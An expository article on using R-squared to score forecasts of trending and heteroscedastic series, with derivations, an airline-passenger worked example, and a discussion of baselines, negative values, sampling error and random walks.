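# R-squared as a score for forecasts of trending and unevenly variable series

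## What R-squared measures, and two scores that share the name

R-squared (R²), or the coefficient of determination, is a score that compares predictions with the values that occurred. It is 1 when every prediction is exactly right and 0 when the predictions have the same total squared error as a flat line at the average of the data. Statisticians introduced R² to describe how well a regression line fits the data used to estimate it. Forecasters later adopted it to score predictions of quantities such as sales, river flows and share returns. R² behaves differently when used for forecasts, especially if a series grows over time or varies far more in some periods than in others.

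Part of the trouble with R² is that many researchers also use the name for the squared correlation between forecasts and actual values, which measures whether the two move together but not whether they are close. For one set of twelve airline-traffic forecasts, worked through below, the first quantity is about 0.54 and the squared correlation is about 0.955.

### Forecasts, errors and kinds of series

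A point forecast is a single number for a future value, such as 21 loaves tomorrow, with no range or probability around it. To test a forecasting model, an analyst holds back the latest stretch of the data (the test window), fits the model to the earlier data, and compares its forecasts with what happened in the window. In FOI's course slides *Forecasting in R*, a "forecast error" is a miss on test data, while a "residual" is a miss on the fitting data. The distinction matters because the fitting procedure has already made the residuals as small as it could.

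Suppose a bakery sells 20, 24, 22 and 30 loaves over a four-day test window, and the forecasts were 21, 23, 24 and 26. The errors, actual minus forecast, are −1, 1, −2 and 4. Their squares add up to 22, the sum of squared errors (SSE). Dividing by four gives the mean squared error (MSE), 5.5 squared loaves. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is about 2.3 loaves. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, 2 loaves.

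Whether 2 loaves is a good result depends on how a simpler method, called the baseline, would have done. The most common baseline is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. If the bakery sold 25 loaves on the day before the window, the naive forecast is 25. The seasonal version repeats the value from the same season a year earlier, so last July's sales become the forecast for this July. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) calls comparison with simple baselines essential.

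Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* defines a stationary series as one whose statistical properties, such as its mean and variance, stay constant over time. The bakery's sales would be stationary if they hovered around 24 loaves with the same scatter year after year. Sales that climb by 5% a year are non-stationary, because their mean moves. A random walk is also non-stationary. Each of its values is the last one plus an unpredictable step, like the running total of a gambler who wins or loses a dollar on every coin toss. A heteroscedastic series is one whose variability around its expected value differs from one period to another. The bakery's sales would be heteroscedastic if they typically strayed 2 loaves from the expected figure on weekdays and 15 on public holidays. Hewamalage and colleagues count changing variance as a form of non-stationarity, alongside trends, seasonality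 and sudden breaks.

### The two formulas

R² sets the squared errors of the forecasts against those of a constant:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{SSE}{SST} = 1-\frac{\sum_t (y_t-f_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_t$ is the actual value at time $t$, $f_t$ is the forecast, $\bar y$ is the mean of the actual values, and SST is the total sum of squares. The bakery's four daily values average 24 loaves, with deviations of −4, 0, −2 and 6, so SST is 56 and R² is 1 − 22/56, or 0.61. Dividing SSE and SST by the number of forecasts gives the MSE and the variance of the actual values, so R² is also 1 − MSE/variance. Within one test window that variance is the same for every model, so R² and MSE always rank models in the same order.

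The constant can be the series mean or another value, such as zero. SAS's *Statistics of Fit*, a page of software documentation, lists a total sum of squares around each. For forecasts, the constant is usually the mean of the test window. Minimize Regret's *R-squared as Forecast Evaluation Metric*, a blog post defending the score, points out that this gives the constant an advantage, since nobody knows that mean until the window ends. A forecast that does worse than the constant gets a negative R². A skill score is one minus the ratio of a model's error to the error of a stated baseline, and R² is the skill score that uses squared error and a constant baseline.

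The squared correlation has a different formula:

$$r^2=\frac{\left(\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)(f_t-\bar f)\right)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2\,\sum_t (f_t-\bar f)^2}$$

For the bakery, r² is 0.79. The formula subtracts the forecasts' mean $\bar f$ and divides by their spread, so r² doesn't depend on the forecasts' level or scale. If the baker adds 100 loaves to every forecast, r² is still 0.79, while R² falls to about −707. Squaring also removes the sign of the correlation, so forecasts that fall linearly as sales rise have a correlation of −1 but a perfect r² of 1.

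How did two such different quantities come to share a name? In the setting where R² began, they are equal. Take a regression and write each actual value's distance from the mean as the fitted value's distance plus the residual. Squaring and adding up gives

$$\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2=\sum_t (f_t-\bar y)^2+\sum_t (y_t-f_t)^2+2\sum_t (f_t-\bar y)(y_t-f_t)$$

Least squares chooses the intercept and slopes that minimize SSE. At that minimum, the residuals must sum to zero and have zero correlation with every predictor, because otherwise changing the intercept or a slope would reduce SSE further. Fitted values are a weighted sum of the predictors plus a constant, so the residuals are uncorrelated with them too, and the last term is zero. Total variation is then the sum of an "explained" part and SSE, and R² is the explained share. The squared correlation, r², equals the same share. Since $y$ is $f$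 plus a residual uncorrelated with $f$, the covariance of $y$ and $f$ is the variance of $f$, which makes r² the variance of the fitted values divided by the variance of the actual ones.

Gundersen (2021), in *Coefficient of Determination*, stresses that the split holds for least squares with an intercept but not in general. The popular reading of R² as "variance explained" also depends on least squares. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, a paper on models of brain recordings, traces this reading to the fact that predictions and errors are orthogonal in ordinary least squares on the training set. In a test window, the coefficients come from older data, so the new errors need not average zero or be uncorrelated with the forecasts.

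The formulas can give different values, and researchers don't agree on which one to call R². In 1985 the statistician Tarald Kvålseth classified eight existing definitions of R² and proposed a ninth, according to *Pitfalls of R2*, the guide to kvr2, a software package for comparing them. In genetics, *Generalizability of polygenic prediction models* includes the squared correlation among the three most common definitions of R² on test data. In chemistry, *Quantitative Structure–Reactivity Relationships for Synthesis Planning* finds no universal convention for either R² or r² and recommends that authors always specify which quantity they mean. From here on, R² means 1 − SSE/SST and r² means the squared correlation.

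### Splitting R² into correlation, scale and bias

An exact formula connects the two scores. *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (Gupta, Kling and colleagues, 2009) credits it to earlier work, including a 1988 paper by Murphy on skill scores. In hydrology, the field of Gupta, Kling and colleagues, R² for simulated river flow is called Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE).

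Let $s_f$ and $s_y$ be the standard deviations of the forecasts and the actual values. The MSE is the average of the squared differences between forecast and actual value. The average of any squared quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance, so

$$MSE=(\bar f-\bar y)^2+s_f^2+s_y^2-2r\,s_f s_y$$

Dividing by $s_y^2$, which is SST over the number of forecasts, and subtracting the result from 1 gives

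$$R^2=2r\frac{s_f}{s_y}-\left(\frac{s_f}{s_y}\right)^2-\left(\frac{\bar f-\bar y}{s_y}\right)^2$$

Adding and subtracting r² completes the square:

$$R^2=r^2-\left(r-\frac{s_f}{s_y}\right)^2-\left(\frac{\bar f-\bar y}{s_y}\right)^2$$

(The standard deviations have to divide by $n$. Many programs divide by $n-1$ by default, and then the last term comes out slightly too small and the sum fails to match.)

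R² can never exceed the correlation term, r², because every term after it is a subtracted square. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat r² as the potential value of the score. It is the R² we would get by replacing each forecast $f$ with $a+bf$, choosing the best $a$ and $b$ after the outcomes are known.

The scale term, $(r-s_f/s_y)^2$, which Murphy calls conditional bias, penalises forecasts that swing too much or too little. It is zero when the spread of the forecasts is $r$ times that of the data, rather than equal to it. With a correlation of 0.6 and no bias, forecasts with the same spread as the data score 0.20, and shrinking their swings to 60% raises the score to 0.36. Shrinking helps because the part of the forecasts' variation that doesn't match the data only adds to the squared error. Gupta and colleagues consider this a defect for their purposes, because a hydrologist who tunes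 a model to maximise the score will tend to get a simulated river whose floods are too small.

The bias term, $((\bar f-\bar y)/s_y)^2$, is the square of the average error, measured in standard deviations of the data. Murphy calls it unconditional bias. Because $s_y$ is in the denominator, the same average error lowers the score less in a window where the data vary more. Gupta and colleagues warn that in basins with highly variable flow, a model can have a large error in total water volume with little effect on its score.

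For a least-squares regression on its own fitting data, both penalties are zero, which is the earlier equality in another form. For other forecasts, very different faults can produce the same score. A forecast gets an R² of 0.8 if it is perfect apart from a constant miss of 0.45 standard deviations, if it has the right mean and perfect correlation but swings 45% too widely, or if it has the right mean and spread but a correlation of 0.9. *Evaluating Catchment Models as Multiple Working Hypotheses* (2020) demonstrates the same thing by damaging a flow series in 20 equal steps for each kind of fault. The score fell most slowly for bias, reaching 0.80 at step 16, compared with step 10 for variability and step 3 for correlation.

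Researchers still use variants of the identity. Song and Ding (2026), in *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity*, study forecasts of financial returns, with zero instead of the mean as the constant. Their version is $2ag-g^2-u$, where $a$ is the alignment between forecasts and outcomes, $g$ is the size of the forecasts relative to the outcomes, and $u$ is the scatter among forecasts from repeated fits of one model. The first two terms match the middle equation above, without the means. Averaging the repeated forecasts removes $u$. They compared 14 kinds of model and found that when complex models did worse than simpler ones, it was mostly because their forecasts were too large for how well they aligned with the outcomes. Squared correlations would not have shown this, because r² doesn't depend on the forecasts' size.

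### A worked case: airline passengers in 1960

The AirPassengers series gives monthly totals of international airline passengers, in thousands, from 1949 to 1960. R Documentation's *Monthly Airline Passenger Numbers 1949-1960* calls it the classic data of Box and Jenkins, whose textbook made it a standard example. The series has a strong trend and a summer peak, and its seasonal swings widen as it grows. The busiest month had 44 thousand more passengers than the quietest in 1949, and 232 thousand more in 1960. The values below come from the copy at mldata (2005), a data repository. The test window is 1960, and the seasonal naive forecast for each month is the figure for the same month of 1959.

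| Month | Forecast (1959) | Actual (1960) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 360 | 417 | 57 |
| February | 342 | 391 | 49 |
| March | 406 | 419 | 13 |
| April | 396 | 461 | 65 |
| May | 420 | 472 | 52 |
| June | 472 | 535 | 63 |
| July | 548 | 622 | 74 |
| August | 559 | 606 | 47 |
| September | 463 | 508 | 45 |
| October | 407 | 461 | 54 |
| November | 362 | 390 | 28 |
| December | 405 | 432 | 27 |

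Every forecast is too low, so the MAE equals the average error, 47.8 thousand passengers. The SSE is 30,856, which gives an RMSE of 50.7. The SST around the 1960 mean of 476.2 is 66,473.7, so R² is 0.536. This matches the 0.54 that Minimize Regret reports for the same forecast.

The correlation between the two years is 0.977, so r² is 0.955. The standard deviation is 66.9 for the forecasts and 74.4 for the actual values, a ratio of 0.898. The scale penalty is (0.977 − 0.898)², or 0.006, and the bias penalty is (47.8/74.4)², or 0.413. Subtracting both penalties from r² gives 0.955 − 0.006 − 0.413 = 0.536, as expected.

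So last year's figures had the seasonal shape almost exactly right but missed the growth. Minimize Regret describes the 0.54 as more than half of the variance explained. That is fine as a comparison with the test mean, but "explained" is a strained word for it. Dividing the explained sum of squares by the total, which equals R² in a fitted regression, gives 1.22 here, and a share of the variance can't exceed 1. The other 46% is mostly bias, which accounts for 89% of the MSE, rather than a failure to track the variation between months.

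A forecaster at the end of 1959 could have corrected for that by adding 47.3 thousand to each forecast, the amount by which the monthly average had risen between 1958 and 1959. This raises R² to 0.949 and lowers the RMSE to 16.8, though the improvement is partly luck, as the rise a year earlier had been only 12.6. The squared correlation is 0.955 both before and after the correction, so anyone comparing the two forecasts by r² would have found them equally good.

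### Armstrong's principle

The best-known objection to using R-squared in forecasting comes from J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School, who edited a handbook of forecasting principles. In *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2001), he writes, "Do not use R-square to compare forecasting models". He applies this even to data that was not used to fit the model, such as a test window. He gives several reasons, which do not all concern the same quantity.

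His first reason is that R² overlooks bias, so a model can have a perfect score even when its forecasts are far from the actual values. This is true of r², the squared correlation, but not of R², which reaches 1 only when every error is zero. In the airline case, bias lowered the forecast's R² by 0.413, more than any other fault did. The objection still matters in practice because people still use r² to measure accuracy. *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data* reports that r and r² are among the most widely used measures of model performance in many disciplines, despite repeated advice against them.

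Armstrong's other reasons apply to both scores, though with unequal force. He notes that a model could score zero with perfect forecasts, if the data did not vary and the model got the mean right. Strictly, both formulas then divide zero by zero. The practical version is a series that barely moves. If the actual values alternate between 99 and 101 and the forecast is always 100, no error is larger than about 1%, and R² is exactly 0. (A constant forecast has no correlation with anything, so r² does not even exist.)

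He also objects that the score carries little information about effect size and has no obvious relation to economic value. This is true of both scores. An airline could not tell from either 0.536 or 0.955 that it was about to be short of seats for 48,000 passengers a month.

Some of Armstrong's evidence concerns regressions on past data, where the two scores coincide. In 1961, Ames and Reiter regressed randomly chosen American economic series on two to six other randomly chosen series, and could usually "explain" over half the variance. Armstrong himself labelled a table of random numbers as sales of caribou chips in 31 countries and let a stepwise procedure choose 8 predictors out of 30. After he dropped three outliers, the adjusted R² (a version with a deduction for the number of predictors) was 0.85. These results are good reasons to distrust a high score on fitting data, but much weaker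 reasons to distrust one on a test window, where we would not expect the eight chosen columns of random numbers to keep predicting anything.

Armstrong also cites Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with very different shapes but the same regression statistics. He gives their common R² as 0.82, but that is the correlation, and R² is 0.67. The error doesn't affect his point, because a single summary number cannot reveal a curve or an outlier, whichever formula produced it.

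Finally, he expected R² to mislead analysts who compare models, though he admitted that he had seen no studies of the question. He inferred this from Slovic and McPhillamy (1974), who found that people give too much weight to measures that are easy to compare, even when they believe those measures have little relevance. R² is easy to compare because it has no units and a maximum of 1.

Minimize Regret defends R², but only on a test window, where extra parameters do not automatically raise the score as they do on fitting data, and the values 1 and 0 keep a definite meaning. This answers Armstrong's objections about bias and overfitting, but not his complaint about effect size. The principle forbids using R² to compare models, but on a single test window R² ranks models exactly as MSE does, so it can do no harm that MSE would not. Across different series the denominators differ, so a model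 with an R² of 0.9 on one series may have larger errors, in the same units, than a model with 0.5 on another.

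## Negative values and the choice of constant baseline

A least-squares regression with an intercept cannot have a negative R² on the data used to fit it, because its SSE on those data never exceeds SST. Least squares chooses the slopes and intercept that minimise SSE, and one available choice is the flat line at the mean, with every slope zero and the intercept $\bar y$, for which SSE equals SST.

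Without an intercept, R² can be negative even on the data used to fit the model. Suppose the bakery sells 10, 9 and 8 loaves on days 1, 2 and 3, and an analyst fits a line that must pass through zero on day 0. The best such line predicts 3.7, 7.4 and 11.1 loaves, and its R² is −24.9.

The guarantee also fails on new data, because least squares fits its coefficients to the training data, and they can predict the test window worse than a flat line at its mean. R-squared then has no lower limit, because the errors can grow without bound while SST stays the same. *The out-of-sample R2* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) gives the range on new data as minus infinity to 1. In *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026), least squares with 600 predictors scored −155 when used to predict how sociable 620 people were from records of smartphone use. Each prediction came from a regression on the other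 619 people.

### The score of a constant forecast

The simplest case is a forecaster who gives the same number, $c$, for every period. Write each error as $(y_t-\bar y)+(\bar y-c)$, square it and add up:

$$\sum_t (y_t-c)^2=\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2+n(\bar y-c)^2$$

The cross term vanishes because deviations from the mean sum to zero. The left side is the SSE of the constant forecast and the first sum on the right is SST, so

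$$R^2=-\frac{(\bar y-c)^2}{s_y^2}$$

A constant forecast's score is the bias penalty from the three-term decomposition, with no correlation to offset it. A constant that misses the test mean by one standard deviation of the test data scores −1, and one that misses by three scores −9. The highest score a constant can have is zero, which requires it to equal the test mean.

Monthly passengers in the airline data averaged 262.5 thousand from 1949 to 1959 and 476.2 thousand in 1960. The gap of 213.7 thousand is 2.87 standard deviations of the 1960 values. A constant forecast's R² is minus the square of its gap in standard deviations, which gives the −8.24 that Minimize Regret reports for the training mean. Repeating the last observed value, 405 thousand for December 1959, would have given forecasts 71.2 thousand too low on average and an R² of −0.91. The 1959 average, 428.3 thousand, scores −0.41.

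All three constant forecasts have negative scores, but their errors differ widely. The RMSE is 226 thousand passengers for the training mean and 103 thousand for the December figure. In a series that grows this steadily, any constant taken from the past will miss the new level, so a negative score was almost certain before 1960 began. Small errors can also produce a very low score. For the earlier series that alternates between 99 and 101, a constant forecast of 103 scores −9, although it is never wrong by more than about 4%.

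### A baseline that no forecaster had

R² compares forecasts with the test mean, which, as Minimize Regret points out, has no bias and gets the total over the whole window exactly right. Anyone who knew the test mean for the airline series in December 1959 would have known that airlines would carry 5.714 million passengers the next year. A negative R² therefore means that the forecasts had a larger total squared error than a flat line drawn with hindsight, which doesn't imply that anyone could have done better at the time.

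The best possible forecast can have a negative expected score. If the values of a series vary independently around a fixed mean, with variance $\sigma^2$, no forecast made in advance has a smaller expected squared error than that mean. But the test mean is the constant that best fits the values that occurred, so over a window of $n$ values its expected MSE is $\sigma^2(n-1)/n$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for the true mean. If we pool the squared errors over many such windows, a forecast of the true mean scores $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.09 for windows of 12 values and −0.33 for windows of 4.

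A negative score counts much more against a model when the baseline was available in advance. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) compares inflation models with a random-walk forecast. At a three-month horizon, every model has a negative score, and the worst is −0.93. These models therefore did worse than a forecast anyone could have made at the time.

### Training mean, historical mean and zero

A fairer constant is the mean of the training data, which the forecaster knew. Hawinkel and colleagues use it in their definition of R², which compares a prediction model with a simpler one that ignores all the predictors and always predicts the training mean.

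Finance researchers usually go a step further and update the mean as new data arrive. Goyal and Welch (2004), in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, compared forecasts of stock returns with the historical mean as it stood at the time, because investors had nothing later to go on. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, turned the comparison into a score:

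$$R^2_{OS}=1-\frac{\sum_t (y_t-f_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y_{1:t-1})^2}$$

Here $\bar y_{1:t-1}$ is the average of all values up to the period before $t$. A positive score means that the model had a lower MSE than the running average. Campbell and Thompson calculated the average from returns going back to 1871, while many of their predictors began decades later. They acknowledged that this favored the baseline but kept the longer history because a real investor would have had it too. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) applies the same convention to a standard set of stock-market predictors and finds that all but the dividend-price ratio score below zero.

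The trading firm Jane Street used zero as the constant baseline in a $120,000 forecasting competition. Its score was one minus the weighted sum of squared errors divided by the weighted sum of squared outcomes. Minimize Regret defends the choice, arguing that zero is hard to beat as a forecast of returns. *Hierarchies Everywhere* (Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping, 2022) likewise considers a zero mean generally appropriate for short-term returns. A zero baseline makes little sense for most other series. Temperature forecasts with the same errors would score much higher in kelvins than in degrees Celsius, because the outcomes are much further from zero.

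### How the same forecasts change score and sign

The identity for constant forecasts also converts one convention into another. For any baseline constant $c$,

$$SST_c=SST_{\bar y}+n(\bar y-c)^2$$

so the test mean has the smallest total sum of squares of any constant, and switching to a different constant can only raise the score. If $k$ is the distance between $c$ and the test mean in standard deviations, then

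$$1-R^2_c=\frac{1-R^2_{\bar y}}{1+k^2}$$

For the airline training mean, $k$ is 2.87 and $1+k^2$ is 9.24. The seasonal naive forecast leaves 0.464 of SST unaccounted for when the baseline is the test mean. Switching the baseline to the training mean divides this fraction by 9.24, giving 0.050, and raises R² from 0.54 to 0.95 without any change in the forecasts.

The table gives the R² of three forecasts for 1960 under each convention. (The historical mean here moves each month as the 1960 figures come in, so the identity does not cover it.)

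| Forecast | RMSE | Test mean | Training mean | Historical mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mean, 262.5 | 226.3 | −8.24 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.78 |
| December 1959, 405 | 103.0 | −0.91 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Seasonal naive | 50.7 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The December figure, for a flat forecast of 405, rises from −0.91 to 0.79 when the baseline changes from the test mean to the training mean. Both values are correct, because the forecast is worse than the 1960 average but much better than the average of the previous eleven years. A reader who saw only "R² = 0.79" would be unlikely to guess that the forecast was the same number for all twelve months. With zero as the baseline, even the training mean scores 0.78.

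The forecasts rank in the same order in every column, as they always do within one test window. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) repeats its tests with the historical mean as the baseline, and its adaptive method still does better than the fixed-window methods. The gaps between scores, however, depend on the baseline. The seasonal naive forecast's R² is higher than the December figure's by 1.45 with the test mean as the baseline, 0.16 with the training mean and 0.03 with zero. An improvement of 0.03 in R² can therefore correspond to a drop in RMSE from 103 to 51.

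Roshka (2026), in *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure*, forecasts 93 quarterly series of economic indicators, institutional data and companies' investment ratios. With the test mean of each series as the baseline, the preferred model raises R² from 0.630 to 0.677, a gain of 0.047. The gain is 0.067 when training means are used instead. Roshka attributes this difference to the denominator and notes that the choice of baseline doesn't affect the sign of the gain, since both models have the same denominator.

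The choice of constant does not affect the sign of the gap, but the direction of the change is odd. By the identity, a training mean can only increase the denominator, which would shrink the gap between two fixed sets of forecasts. Some other part of the calculation presumably also changed, perhaps the way of combining the series or the test years. A gain in R² is hard to interpret unless the author states both the constant and the method of averaging.

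### Sampling error in the test data

So far we have treated the score as a fixed property of the forecasts. It is also an estimate from a limited number of outcomes, and most authors report it without a margin of error. Hawinkel and colleagues derived one. Let $V$ be the MSE of the baseline. Both the model's MSE and $V$ are uncertain, and a standard approximation for the variance of a ratio gives

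$$\operatorname{Var}(R^2)\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(MSE)-2(1-R^2)\operatorname{Cov}(MSE,V)+(1-R^2)^2\operatorname{Var}(V)}{V^2}$$

The standard error of R² is the square root of its estimated variance. The covariance between the model's and the baseline's squared errors is usually positive, because a few extreme outcomes raise both. This makes R² less uncertain than it would be if the two were uncorrelated. Dividing R² by its standard error gives a z-statistic, and a value above 1.64 rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the true R² is zero or less.

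Confidence intervals for R² can be very wide. Hawinkel and colleagues predicted traits of 62 oilseed rape plants from the activity of 5,000 genes. R² was 0.72 for leaf width (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.86), 0.42 for the number of seeds (0.03 to 0.82), and −0.02 for the width of the root system (−0.35 to 0.31). The last result is compatible with both a useless model and a moderately good one. To choose between two models of the same outcome, Hawinkel and colleagues recommend comparing the MSEs directly, which avoids approximating the variance of a ratio.

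They also tested two ways of combining scores from several held-out parts of a data set. One can add up all the squared errors before calculating a single R², or calculate an R² for each part and average them. In their simulations the single R² was unbiased. The average was far too low in small samples when each part had its own variance in the denominator, and some of the bias remained with 100 observations. One reason is that a part that happens to vary little can produce an R² of −5, while no other part can score above 1 to offset it. Averaging R² over many short test windows carries the same risk.

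### Sampling error in the training data

A model with informative predictors can also score below zero because it was fitted to too little data. Errors in the estimated coefficients then reduce accuracy more than the predictors improve it, a problem Clark and McCracken (2009) study in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*.

Campbell and Thompson describe a case from the 1930s, when company earnings were very high relative to share prices. In theory, that points to high future returns. But the regression had estimated the coefficient with the wrong sign, so it forecast that shares would do worse than safe assets, which lowered its score. Over the full period, only four of their nine valuation and interest-rate predictors had a positive monthly score. Replacing wrong-signed coefficients and negative forecasts with zero almost always improved the scores and never made them worse. In an earlier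 version of the paper, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, they add that a variable with a real and stable relation to returns is quite likely to forecast poorly for a long stretch.

Tipton gives a formula for the size of this effect in least-squares regression. Let $\rho^2$ be the share of the variance that the predictors would explain if we knew the coefficients exactly. With $N$ observations and $p$ predictors, the expected R² on a held-out observation is

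$$E[R^2]\approx\frac{N\psi-1}{N-1},\qquad \psi=\rho^2-\frac{(1-\rho^2)(p+1)}{(N-p-1)D}$$

The fraction in $\psi$ is the penalty for estimating $p+1$ coefficients. $D$ lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when every observation has the same potential influence on the fitted line and falls when a few observations have extreme predictor values.

If ten predictors truly explain 10% of the variance and $D$ is 1, the expected R² is −0.02 with 100 observations and 0.09 with 1,000, even though the predictors are equally informative in both cases. With 100 observations, they would need to explain about 12% of the variance for the expected R² to be positive.

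In the smartphone study, Tipton also ran a regression with 100 predictors instead of 600. Many of the predictors had a few extreme values, and $D$ was only 0.35. They would have had to explain 36% of the variance for R² to reach zero, but they appeared to explain only 7% to 20%. The realised R² was −0.171. The correlation between predictions and outcomes was still 0.24, so the model ranked people better than chance, but its predictions were spread far too widely. Ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, raised R² to 0.079 with the same predictors.

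These results undermine the usual reading of a negative score, that the predictors contain no information. Simulations of stock returns in *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* likewise show that the average R² stays negative even when the simulated returns are predictable. A negative score is still relevant to deciding whether to use the fitted model as it stands, because badly estimated coefficients can make its forecasts poor even when the predictors are good.

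### When observations are not independent

Both sets of formulas come from settings without a time order, such as plants in a field or people in a survey, and must be applied with care to trending series. Hawinkel and colleagues assume that the data have the same mean inside and outside the sample. The expected MSE of the training mean is then $(N+1)/N$ times the variance of the data, where the extra $1/N$ comes from the error in estimating the mean. For the airline series up to 1959, this gives about 11,500. The actual MSE of the training mean in 1960 was 51,200, because the level had risen.

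The standard error also depends on how much independent information the errors contain. All twelve errors of the seasonal naive forecast for 1960 are positive, which would happen about once in 4,000 tries if their signs were independent coin tosses. They all include the same missed growth, so a formula that treats them as independent will give a standard error that is too small.

Tipton assumes independent observations and errors of equal variance, so the formula does not directly apply to a series with persistent shocks or changing volatility. Tipton points to a 2026 paper in which Zevallos and Rubesam derive the expected R² for forecasters who re-estimate their model on a rolling or expanding window. Their derivation is closer to how forecasters work, but it does not account for the uneven influence of observations that $D$ measures.

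Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, examines how long a test window has to be, including the case of normal and independent errors. If the errors of two models are also independent of each other, the ratio of their MSEs follows an F distribution. With 12 forecasts, one MSE has to be about 2.7 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. With 100 forecasts, it has to be about 1.4 times the other. These figures are only a rough guide, because the two models' errors are rarely independent in practice. An unexpected boom, for example, will usually throw off both forecasts at once.

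The score also depends on the choice of test window. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, observe that the results of forecast tests depend on where the analyst divides the data, and that no guidance existed on where to divide it. In the airline series, the seasonal naive forecast scores 0.54 against the test mean for 1960, 0.46 for 1959, and 0.92 for 1958, when traffic hardly grew.

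## Trends and random walks: why R-squared approaches one

The length of the test window also affects the score. Suppose a forecaster predicted airline traffic for each month of 1960 by repeating the previous month's figure. R² for those twelve forecasts is 0.49. If the forecaster had used the same method from January 1950 through December 1960, R² over the eleven years would have been 0.91. About half of the improvement comes from smaller errors in the early years, when traffic was lighter. The other half comes from the denominator of R², the variance of the monthly figures. Annual traffic more than trebled between 1950 and 1960, so this variance is 2.4 times as large over the eleven years as within 1960.

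In any series that trends or wanders, the values stray further from their mean as the window lengthens, so SST grows faster than the number of observations. A longer window does not in itself increase the error of a forecast made one period ahead.

### R-squared for a random walk

A random walk isolates the effect, because it has no seasons and its steps do not get larger. Each value is the previous value plus a step with mean zero and variance $s^2$, independent of all earlier steps. Nobody can predict the step, so the naive forecast is the best possible. Its error is the step, so its expected SSE over $n$ forecasts is $ns^2$.

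For SST, it helps to replace deviations from the mean with differences between pairs of values:

$$\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i<j}(y_j-y_i)^2$$

Two values $k$ periods apart differ by the sum of $k$ independent steps, so their expected squared difference is $ks^2$. A window of $n$ values contains $n-k$ such pairs. Adding up over all the gaps gives

$$E[SST]=\frac{s^2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}k(n-k)=\frac{s^2(n^2-1)}{6}$$

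Expected SSE grows in proportion to $n$ and expected SST roughly in proportion to $n^2$. Dividing one by the other,

$$R^2\approx 1-\frac{6n}{n^2-1}\approx 1-\frac{6}{n}$$

| Values in the window | Approximate R² of the naive forecast |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.03 |
| 12 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 0.90 |
| 250 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

The step variance cancels out, so a forecaster who is typically wrong by a cent on a share price that moves by a cent a day gets the same score as one who is typically wrong by $100 on a price that moves by $100 a day. The RMSE is about $s$ in every row of the table.

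The formula is a ratio of two expectations, which differs from the expected score. SST varies widely between walks because some drift far from where they began and others stay close. For windows of 250 values, the average R² is about 0.96, whereas the formula gives 0.98. About one walk in twenty scores below 0.89 and about one in twenty above 0.99, although every forecast is the best possible and the errors are equally large on average.

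The score also depends on the forecast horizon as a fraction of the window length. If each forecast repeats the value from $h$ periods earlier, the expected squared error is $hs^2$, and R² is roughly $1-6h/n$. Over 250 trading days, about a year, this gives 0.98 for forecasts one day ahead, 0.88 for five days and 0.52 for twenty. A forecaster who names one value at the start and never updates it does much worse, because the errors grow as fast as the deviations from the mean. The ratio of expectations then gives an R² of about −2 however long the window is, even though nobody could have made a better forecast from that starting point.

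### Adding a trend

Now let the walk rise by an average of $d$ per period, and write $\delta$ for $d/s$, the drift as a fraction of the typical step. The trend adds $d^2n(n^2-1)/12$ to expected SST, a term that grows with the cube of the window length. The naive forecast misses the drift every time, so its expected squared error rises to $s^2+d^2$. Together these give

$$R^2\approx 1-\frac{12n(1+\delta^2)}{(n^2-1)(2+n\delta^2)}$$

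A drift half the size of the typical step raises the naive forecast's R² even though it makes the forecast's MSE 25% higher. R² rises from 0.50 to 0.75 for a series of 12 values, and from 0.976 to 0.999 for a series of 250.

A forecaster who knew the drift and added it to each forecast would remove the extra error, cutting the MSE by a fifth. Over 12 values, this would raise R² from 0.75 to 0.80. Over 250 values, it would raise R² by only 0.0002, which would not show in a table rounded to three decimals.

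The trend and the random wandering contribute equally to SST when the window is $n=2/\delta^2$ periods long, and the trend contributes more in longer windows. With a drift of half a step, that length is only 8 periods. For daily share prices, where the drift is perhaps 3% of a typical day's movement, it is about 2,200 trading days, or nearly nine years. So the high scores of one-day-ahead forecasts of share prices over a year or two come mainly from random wandering, and the long-run rise of the market contributes little.

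### The same forecasts in levels and in changes

Anyone who forecasts the next value of a series also forecasts the change from the last value. If a share closes at $100 and the forecast for tomorrow is $101, the forecast change is $1. If tomorrow's price is $103, the error is $2 either way. MSE and MAE are therefore identical in levels and in changes, but R² is not, because the variance in its denominator is different:

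$$(1-R^2_{\text{levels}})\operatorname{Var}(y)=MSE=(1-R^2_{\text{changes}})\operatorname{Var}(\Delta y)$$

Here $\Delta y$ is the change from one period to the next. The forecaster who repeated last month's airline traffic had an R² in levels of 0.49 for 1960 and 0.91 for the eleven years. The R² in changes was −0.002 for 1960 and −0.005 for the eleven years. This forecaster always predicts a change of zero, which cannot do better than predicting the average change every month.

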